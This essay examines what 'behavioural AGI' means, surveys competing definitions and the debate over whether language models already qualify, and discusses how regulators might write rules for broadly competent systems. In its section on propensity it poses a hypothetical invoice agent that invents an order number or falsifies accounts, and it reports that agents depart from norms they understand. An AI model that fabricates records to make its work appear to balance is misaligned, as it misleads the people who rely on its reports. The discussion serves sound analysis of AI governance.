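# Behavioural AGI: what the term means and whether rules can be written for systems with broad competence

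## What "behavioural AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which in practice means tasks that don't require a body. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it. Under a behavioural definition, a system counts as an AGI if it can do enough kinds of task well enough, regardless of how it works internally.

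The phrase comes from Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a set of slides from 2026, he wrote, "Behavioural AGI is very close." He argues that the most capable AI models, with the right software around them, can already do a significant share of the work that people do at computers. He lists memory and creativity as the main remaining defects. He also concedes that the systems still fall short in insight and judgment, but he says they stall at a level above most entry-level employees, and he expects them to get past it.

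"Behavioural AGI" is an uncommon phrase. Most authors who mean the same thing write about capability-based or performance-based definitions, so those are the terms to search for in the literature.

### Three kinds of definition

Lazar sorts definitions of AGI into cognitive, capability-based and outcome-based ones.

He credits the cognitive definition to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On this view, an AGI reaches at least human level at every cognitive function, including language, perception, planning, reasoning, memory, common sense and metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking). Hassabis holds a demanding version of this view. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, the journalist Kantrowitz (2026) told him that OpenAI's Sam Altman wishes everyone would agree that the industry has already passed AGI. Hassabis disagreed. He said an AGI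 must have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the ability to devise a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and he would add an athlete's control of a body. He called learning "almost a defining feature" and noted that nobody has yet worked out how to make a model keep learning after it is deployed. He put AGI five to ten years away.

Within a single year, one informed person called AGI very close and another put it most of a decade away, but the two need not disagree over any fact about the machines.

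Lazar credits the capability-based definition, which is the behavioural one, to "Legg and co", meaning Shane Legg, also of Google DeepMind, and his colleagues. In Lazar's summary, such a system works across domains, performs at least as well as a human expert, and is autonomous, achieving its goals without supervision. Legg co-wrote *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI". Its first principle for a good definition is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", so an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. "Levels of AGI" argues that whether a machine thinks is a separate question from what it can do, and that the second is far easier to measure and matters more for judging the machine's effects.

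Lazar's summary is stricter than the paper by Morris and colleagues, which applies the word AGI to systems well below expert level and treats autonomy as something that designers and users choose, within the limits of what the system can do. The best-known industry definition, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, does include autonomy. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

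Outcome-based definitions define AGI by its effect on society. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that tests AI systems, gives $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP as examples. Lazar wonders whether such definitions are too ambiguous. Morris and colleagues object more concretely that a system may be able to do valuable work but never do it because of law, ethics or custom. If every government banned a machine that could do all office work, the machine would produce no growth or profit, so it would not count as AGI under an outcome-based definition, though it would under a behavioural one.

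Cognitive and behavioural definitions are harder to separate than the slides suggest. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It tests each faculty by what a system accomplishes and stays neutral about the mechanism, even though the division into faculties looks like a cognitive definition. Hassabis also names achievements when he explains what he means by creativity. The remaining difference is mostly the choice of task. Cognitive testers want tasks that isolate one faculty, while behavioural testers want tasks that people value, regardless of which faculties the system uses.

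Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If they are right, the behavioural and cognitive definitions will cover much the same systems, and the difference between them will matter little. But a machine might compensate for a weak memory by keeping very good written notes, and it could then meet the behavioural definition without meeting the cognitive one. This possibility is relevant because memory is one of the two defects Lazar lists.

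Lazar once used a cognitive definition. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) described AGI as a system that can perform any cognitive function humans perform, at least as well as the median human, and they judged the systems of the day to be far from it. Comparing that "far" with the "very close" of 2026 would not reliably show how much progress was made in between, because the definition changed as well as the systems.

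### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on the arms races that new technologies might set off, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud defined AGI partly by comparing its inner workings with the brain's. It would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". He also defined it by what people could do with it. It would acquire and reason with general knowledge, and people could use it in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

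Morris and colleagues class this as a definition that stresses process as well as capability. That is fair to the sentence itself, but Gubrud immediately added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. They only had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He feared a military production system that could run itself and take orders "without delay or resistance", and this fear did not depend on whether the machine understood anything. He also expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to bypass human equivalence as they became more capable.

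Few people noticed the paper. In 2001 Legg, unaware of it, suggested the same term to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a book, which came out in 2007. The book's description, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, again mixed inner and outer features: an AGI would have some self-understanding and self-control, and it would solve varied problems, including ones it "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Legg and Goertzel also popularised a simpler definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues object that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and most later work on behavioural definitions has been an attempt to specify both.

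AGI is one of many related terms for advanced AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists 101 definitions of 69 such terms, and writers often use the terms interchangeably. Strong AI is the philosopher John Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and understands things. Human-level AI is AI as skilled as people. Many writers use it as a synonym for AGI, although the name doesn't specify how wide a range of tasks the AI can do. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether it is general or narrow. Frontier AI is the most capable AI at a given time, so the term covers different systems as new ones are released.

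### Models, agents and what they tend to do

To illustrate the rest of the vocabulary, suppose a company hands its supplier invoices to an AI system. The system reads each emailed invoice, checks it against an order in a spreadsheet, drafts the payment, and writes to the supplier if the figures differ.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps and adjusts to the result of each. It consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox by itself. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In this example, the harness provides a login to the mailbox, a link to the spreadsheet, a file of notes on past suppliers, and a standing instruction to ask the finance manager about any bill above £5,000.

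If the company keeps the model and improves the harness, an agent that was useless at the job may become good at it. Burnell and colleagues admit that it is awkward to call the improved agent more intelligent, much as it would be to say that a person gets cleverer by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product that customers use. On a behavioural definition, the candidate for AGI is therefore the agent rather than the model inside it. Lazar's claim already has this form, since he speaks of "models + harnesses".

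A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The company might take 200 old invoices that its accountants have already settled and count how many the agent handles correctly. The count would mean little if those invoices were in the model's training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test items that developers have never seen, and an outside party to check the results. One run is also not enough, because these models' outputs depend partly on chance, and an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task later.

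Suppose the agent gets 195 of the 200 right. That is evidence of capability, which is what a system can do when somebody sets it up and prompts it to do the task. Results in daily use may be worse. Morris and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator. They rated its pictures at expert level, but it may have performed one level lower for most users because few knew how to word their requests.

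Propensity is what a system tends to do when it is left to act. If a bill arrives with no matching order and the instructions do not cover the case, the agent can write to the finance manager or make up an order number so that the books balance. It is capable of either, and we cannot tell from the 200 settled invoices which it will do, or how often. Burnell and colleagues call propensities critical to deployment decisions but leave a full account of them outside their framework. Lazar sees the same gap between capability and propensity in moral matters. He rates the moral analysis of current language models at the level of human experts or better, but adds that agents demonstrably depart from norms they understand.

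The word "behavioural" can mislead, because a behavioural definition of AGI concerns only what an agent is capable of doing, while "behaviour" ordinarily means whatever an agent does, honest or not. An agent that could keep perfect accounts but sometimes falsified them might still qualify as AGI, though the falsification would matter a good deal to anyone who wants to regulate it.

### Whom a rule covers and what it requires

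Rules for such systems have two parts, which discussions of AGI tend to treat as one even though lawmakers can get one right and the other wrong. A coverage rule determines which systems or developers a law or policy applies to. The EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models is an example. A requirement determines what a covered system or its developer must do.

Each failure has occurred with older technologies. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the general problem "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers aim a rule at a technical feature that stands in for their real goal, and the feature later stops matching that goal. In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Exporters of a covered machine knew what the rules required, but the rule for deciding which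 machines were covered failed. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, officials had to move the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls did less and less to keep computing power from adversaries.

The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s clearly bound the Soviet Union, but what it required was slightly wrong. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and the treaty's wording banned placing such weapons "in orbit". Soviet engineers then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

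Both failures could occur in a law that covers the invoice agent. A legislature could cover every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation, which an official can check from the developer's records, and then require only that covered models be safe in all uses. The developer would know that the law applied but not how to comply, since nobody can list all the uses. Or the legislature could require that an agent with access to a bank account log each payment and stop when its owner tells it to, which an engineer can build and an inspector can test. But if the statute imposed that duty only on "artificial general intelligence", the company using the invoice agent could not tell whether the agent had to comply.

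## Whether behaviour is enough to show general intelligence

A company that hands its invoices to an AI agent needs to know only what the agent can do, but someone who asks whether the agent is intelligent usually wants to know more. Most people think of intelligence as whatever in a mind produces clever behaviour. On that view, a behavioural test gives evidence of intelligence, but the evidence can mislead because very different things can produce the same behaviour.

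In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that behavioural evidence is enough to show general intelligence and that such evidence already exists. The four come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They concluded that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. Critics began to respond within days, and *Nature* later printed some of the replies.

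### The argument

The case fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave.
2. We should judge machines by the same standard.
3. General intelligence consists of enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and current language models show both.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of that behaviour.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

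The premise about the best explanation follows the reading of a critic, Vannacci, who in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* takes the argument to be an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference of measles from a rash. The rest is close to the wording in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Chen and colleagues write that we don't peer inside other people's heads to verify that they understand, and that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.

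They define breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth as strong performance within those domains. They admit that any exact threshold for "enough" would be arbitrary, so they use clear cases to set it. A person has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the University of California's account of the article. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models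 have reached the expert tier, and that nobody should demand the superhuman tier, since hardly any human meets it. Demis Hassabis, by contrast, wants an AGI to be capable of what Einstein did, which they would call superintelligence.

They argue that many of the usual objections also demand more of machines than of people. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and cognitive biases. Models need far more examples than a child to learn a concept, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Models have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

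### Turing's game and the 73% result

The idea of judging machines by their conversation comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing began with a parlour game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He then asked whether a computer could satisfactorily take the man's part. He meant this question to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

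Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes this to mean that Turing was describing how people come to treat a machine as intelligent, not offering a test of whether it is. If so, Turing offers little support to Chen and colleagues, who want to establish that the machines are intelligent. Their argument needs evidence that the machines perform well, but it doesn't need Turing's support.

The best evidence for the lowest tier is an experiment from the same university. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. (Benjamin Bergen co-wrote this paper, and Leon Bergen co-wrote the *Nature* article.) In each game, one participant, the interrogator, exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for at most five minutes, then said which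 one was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. If the interrogators had guessed at random, they would have judged each system to be the human in about half of its games.

| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
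| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The persona was a set of instructions to write as a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

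With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than the humans did. Without it, the same model with the same knowledge passed 36% of the time, about half as often, which is evidence against the idea that the test measured intelligence. Among other things, the persona made the model hide what it knew. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something were among the most accurate. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk.

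Jones and Bergen themselves say the Turing test measures humanlikeness and doesn't measure intelligence directly. They deny that simple tricks can explain the whole result, because in each game the machine had to seem more human than a real person who was also trying to seem human. This is a fair point about imitation, but it adds little to the evidence for general intelligence. A harder test might also have gone differently. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Most of the interrogators chatted, and the few who tried something strange, or told the witness to ignore its instructions, were right more often. The case for AGI therefore has to depend on the expert tier.

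### Searle's room and Block's table

Two older thought experiments aim to show that behaviour would not be enough even if the machine performed perfectly.

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out other characters, and the rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and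 still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer works.

The Chinese room argument doesn't refute a behavioural definition of AGI, because the definition doesn't require understanding. A room that could do nearly every cognitive task would qualify. The argument is a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues, who claim that we can infer understanding from behaviour and that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan, in a comment on the Daily Nous post, noted that this conflicts with Searle's argument and that the article doesn't address the conflict. A rulebook could contain the right answer about what would happen if someone dropped a glass, but Searle would say that the man following it didn't know what a glass was.

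In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that holds a giant table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types out the next line. It could pass a Turing test of that length, but nearly everyone agrees that it has no intelligence, although the people who wrote the table were intelligent.

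Nobody could build it, because if a speaker has on average only ten sensible choices for each next word, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe holds roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the size doesn't matter. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs, we know that intelligence isn't just a matter of outputs, and how large such a system has to be is then an open question. He adds that we now know it can be much smaller than the universe, because language models are unintelligent systems with generally good outputs.

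Maudlin is right that the table is a counterexample to defining intelligence as nothing more than correct output. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. The table's size also matters if we treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A machine that fits in a building and converses well on any subject can't be looking up most of its answers, so it must be working them out from something far more compact. Millière and Buckner (2026) make a similar point about real systems in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity for memorising is limited, and they also produce text that isn't in the training data.

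Even without a table of all conversations, a model can pass an exam without the competence the exam is meant to test if the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training text, or if it has picked up a superficial pattern that happens to go with the right answers. Millière and Buckner describe models that succeed on a benchmark and then fail on trivial variations of the same tasks, which suggests that they were right for the wrong reasons. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, add that developers now have a financial stake in benchmark scores and increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on artificial data that resembles them. They also cite research on medical models that became unstable after slight changes to the material but stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, so the models must have been relying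 on something other than those inputs.

This worry applies directly to the expert tier, which consists largely of exam and olympiad results. Testers can address it with further behavioural tests, without looking inside the model. They can write new questions, vary the old ones and remove information needed to work out the answer. A model that keeps its score on the new and varied questions, but not on those with missing information, gives much better evidence than one that passed a published exam.

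### Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April 2026, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat minds and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs, when only the mind is one. Vannacci argues that we formed the concept of intelligence from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands, so we have no rival explanation when a person behaves intelligently. But engineers built language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this sufficiently explains their behaviour, which leaves no reason to add intelligence to the explanation. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

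One problem with this is that we know much more about how engineers trained the models than about how the models produce their answers. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude, from the fact that developers trained a model to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. We can't tell how a pupil solves an equation from the fact that her school trained her to pass exams. Developers also train the models for other purposes after the prediction stage. Vannacci grants that nobody can easily trace each output, but he attributes this only to the models' complexity. Leon Bergen, by contrast, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

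The other problem is that no physical system could pass Vannacci's test once we understood how the system worked. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, its mechanism would account for everything a person says, but we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

Maudlin makes a better case for treating machines differently. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how something came about. A shopper can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery is fruit. If she learned that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and it would be silly to accuse her of bias against artificial fruit. We know that a human candidate has a human brain and grew up among people, and that a language model has neither that brain nor that history.

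Maudlin goes further. Another commenter asked him whether any performance, however good, could persuade him that a system very unlike us was intelligent. He said output alone never could, because attributing intelligence to something means believing it does what we do in a similar enough way. This part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means, so better machines won't resolve it.

But one can accept the point about background information without accepting the claim about the word. We can learn a lot about a person from an hour's conversation because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also read a calendar, remember a client's name and notice that a document is missing a page. We don't test for those things because we know from experience with other people to expect them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February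 2026) gives a reason not to assume the same of machines. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and that even in domains where it excels, it will sometimes make errors few humans would make.

Chen and colleagues remark that language models have already given more evidence of general intelligence than we ask of any individual person. That's true, but we can ask for little evidence from one person because we already know a lot about people in general. Holding a machine to the same standard means requiring the same level of ability, and it may take many more tests to find out whether the machine has it.

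### Whether the models have the breadth and depth

Some critics accept that AGI is about competence but deny that language models have enough of it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence. In their view, Chen and colleagues have quietly lowered the standard to doing well on benchmarks. They say that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, respond erratically to changes in wording and rely on people to set up and correct their work. Correct proofs of a few open mathematical problems don't change their minds, because they think the models mostly recombined known techniques quickly.

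The term's history only partly supports the critics. Gubrud's original AGI had to reason with general knowledge, but otherwise it only had to replace people at particular jobs, and a system doesn't need its own goals to do that. The failings the critics list are things models could not do in early 2026, and a new model could overcome some of them. They are still the right kind of evidence, because a tester could check each one.

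Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Low returns are poor evidence about capability because firms may leave a capable system unused. Morris and colleagues made the same argument against outcome-based definitions.

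Autonomy is a harder case. Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals or start anything unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question accurately and did nothing else. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, objected that on one plausible view, a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle shows at most that something can be intelligent without doing this, not that it can be *generally* intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the article, complains of a related slip, the treatment of "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as interchangeable.

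Daniel Story pointed out a similar difficulty with tasks that require a body. Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and some of those tasks involve moving about and handling things. They call this objection anthropocentric bias, but their own definition uses humans as the standard. They could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that don't require a body, as many others do, which would give them a clear claim about a narrower set of tasks.

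In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) also objects that it is circular to treat a language model's text as evidence of thought, because developers optimise the models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. He traces the reliance on behaviour to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that developers have turned this assumption into a design goal.

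Salvaggio's objection is persuasive for the Turing test, where looking human is all that counts, but much less so for tasks with a result that anyone can check. He grants this for programming, since code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. His better examples are tasks such as consoling a lonely person or giving legal advice, where fluent text can be mistaken for success. His objection applies fully to benchmarks in which people judge whether an answer sounds right. The circularity mostly disappears when the benchmark involves running the program or checking the proof, though the system may still have been trained on the test.

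### Same answers, different process

Even if a language model matched people on a wide range of well-designed tests, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would deny that general intelligence is the best explanation, because different processes can produce the same output. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs containing people from photographs without them, and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. Few people would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and a third colleague, lists seven ways in which they believe human and machine judgment differ: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value.

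Their main experimental evidence is a study that Quattrociocchi also co-wrote, on how models rate news sources. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) collected the homepages of 7,715 English-language news outlets and prompted six models to classify each outlet's reliability and political leaning and to give keywords explaining the classification. They analysed the 2,286 outlets that were active and that all six models had classified in a usable format. They used ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets against published standards, as the benchmark.

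The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They were less accurate on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini wrongly rated 32% as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made this error more often with right-leaning outlets. A second service, Media Bias/Fact Check, had also rated 916 of the outlets. Among these, the models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets at the extremes of credibility. Their ratings diverged on medium-credibility outlets, about three-quarters of which GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated as unreliable.

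Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the web address, without the homepage. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the page, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77, compared with 0.79. So GPT-4o mini's verdicts hardly depended on the page's content. In a further comparison, people and models followed the same procedure of choosing criteria from a fixed list, looking up pages and justifying their ratings, but they prioritised different criteria. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that people often withheld judgment when the evidence was mixed, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

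The results fit the claim that the models rely on associations between words, but they don't establish it. Most people could also rate a well-known newspaper from its name, so the web-address result doesn't by itself show that the models judge differently from people. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that the keywords are only indirect evidence of how a model reached its verdict. They write that models "may rely" on such associations, which is more cautious than the later reply in *Nature*. Some of the six models were also small and cheap for their time, and none is representative of the best systems of 2026.

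The researchers observed only behaviour. They found the differences by removing the homepage, asking for reasons and looking at the borderline cases. This is evidence against judging a system by its final answers on easy cases, and it supports a more demanding kind of behavioural test. If two systems work differently, they will usually act differently in some situation, but the tester has to think of that situation to find the difference.

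### When mechanism matters to a regulator

Lawmakers writing a coverage rule can leave most of this dispute to philosophers. If the invoice agent pays a forged bill, the company loses the same sum whether the agent understood the bill, followed a rulebook like the man in Searle's room or found its answer in a table. The harm depends on what the agent did and what it had access to. A legislature can therefore base a rule for broadly competent systems on abilities that testers have demonstrated. Vannacci and Chen could agree on which systems the rule covers and still disagree about whether any of them is intelligent.

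A regulator may also care about properties that a definition of intelligence leaves out. Chen and colleagues hold that autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, but Johnson reports that they think growing autonomy makes shared governance urgent. An oracle that only answers questions and an agent that can move money may be equally intelligent, but a regulator has more reason to worry about the agent.

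Assurance is harder because a regulator who allows a system into use needs grounds for confidence that it will behave acceptably, even in situations nobody tested. Suppose two invoice agents each get 195 of the 200 old invoices right. One compares every bill with the order, while the other has learned that bills in a certain layout were always genuine. Their scores will stay identical until a fraudster copies the layout. We would assume that a human accountant had looked at the order, because we know how accountants work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that people who overestimate what AI systems understand will misplace trust and authority, and making the same assumption about the second agent would be an example.

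Evidence about mechanism could distinguish the two agents before the fraud. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, have gathered such evidence on a small scale for grammar. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that must continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can look for information about singular and plural in the model's internal activity, but finding it there doesn't prove that the model uses it. When they erase that information, the model gets worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it was relying on the information. A similar experiment on the invoice agents would erase whatever represents the order inside each agent and check whether its decision to pay changes.

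*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook on these systems, gives another reason to want such evidence. Small changes often cause models to make mistakes, and what models write about a situation sometimes doesn't match what they do when acting as agents in it. An agent's written explanation of why it paid a bill is therefore not enough to establish why it did.

The more a system's real use will differ from its tests, the more a regulator needs to know about how it works internally. If an agent handles bills from forty regular suppliers and an accountant checks a random sample each week, its record may be enough assurance. An agent that deals with strangers will meet people who look for cases its testers missed, so a good record is weaker evidence of how it will perform.

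Regulators can't yet rely much on interpretability for this. Explaining why an agent makes up an order number is a far larger task than explaining how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, and developers couldn't comply with a law that required a full account of how a system works. A regulator could more reasonably ask about one point at a time, such as whether the decision to pay depends on the order.

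## Breadth, level of skill and independence

The invoice agent got 195 of 200 bills right, but that result covers one job, done to one standard, with a finance manager on hand for anything above £5,000. To call a system generally intelligent because of what it can do, someone has to settle the same three points on a larger scale: which tasks count, how well the system must do them, and how much help people may give it. Changing any of them changes which machines qualify.

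### Which tasks count

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the widest answer, which is every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a single number:

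Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π (pi) is the agent, which here means only a rule for choosing the next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of noughts and crosses is one, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
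- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it measures how well the agent does there.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of weight times performance over all the environments.

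Suppose one environment needs a program of 10 bits and another a program of 20 bits. The first has a weight of about one in a thousand and the second about one in a million, so success in the first counts about a thousand times as much. Simulating the invoice job, with its suppliers, emails in English and occasional fraud, would need a very long program, so skill at that job alone would add almost nothing to the score. An agent gets a high score by learning quickly in many environments, with no help in any of them.

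Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run for ever without producing an answer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning a computer can keep improving its estimate but can't establish how close the estimate is. They concede that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

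The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Still, a definition of general intelligence has to favour some tasks, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows that no method of solving problems beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems counted equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple tasks, while nearly everyone else favours tasks that people do.

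OpenAI's charter focuses on tasks that people pay for, which it calls "most economically valuable work". An advantage of this focus is that economists already measure such work. But Morris and colleagues note that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, even if they sometimes contribute indirectly to a bestselling book or a chief executive's success. Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, objects to definitions based on profits or the share of jobs displaced, because they mix facts about capital and wages with facts about cognition. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the charter, because a system could meet its definition by doing the work better than people, even if employers kept those people on.

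The computer scientist Julian Togelius makes a more serious objection in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), but he first states the economic definition as carefully as he can. An AGI could do a large majority, say 90%, of the economically important tasks that don't involve handling physical things. It would need no more than a simple prompt or a single example, and it would compete with an average human professional on quality, speed and cost. This is better than the charter's wording because it specifies the breadth, level of skill and independence required.

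He then argues that even this version fails, because which tasks are economically important depends on the technology of the day. Monks once copied manuscripts for a living, and typesetting was a trade until desktop publishing. Taken literally, he says, the definition implies that we have already reached AGI several times. He considers two repairs. One is to freeze the list of tasks as it stood in January 2025, but then AGI would mean something else a year later. The other is to include every task that will ever become valuable, but then we would have to wait decades to find out whether a system qualified.

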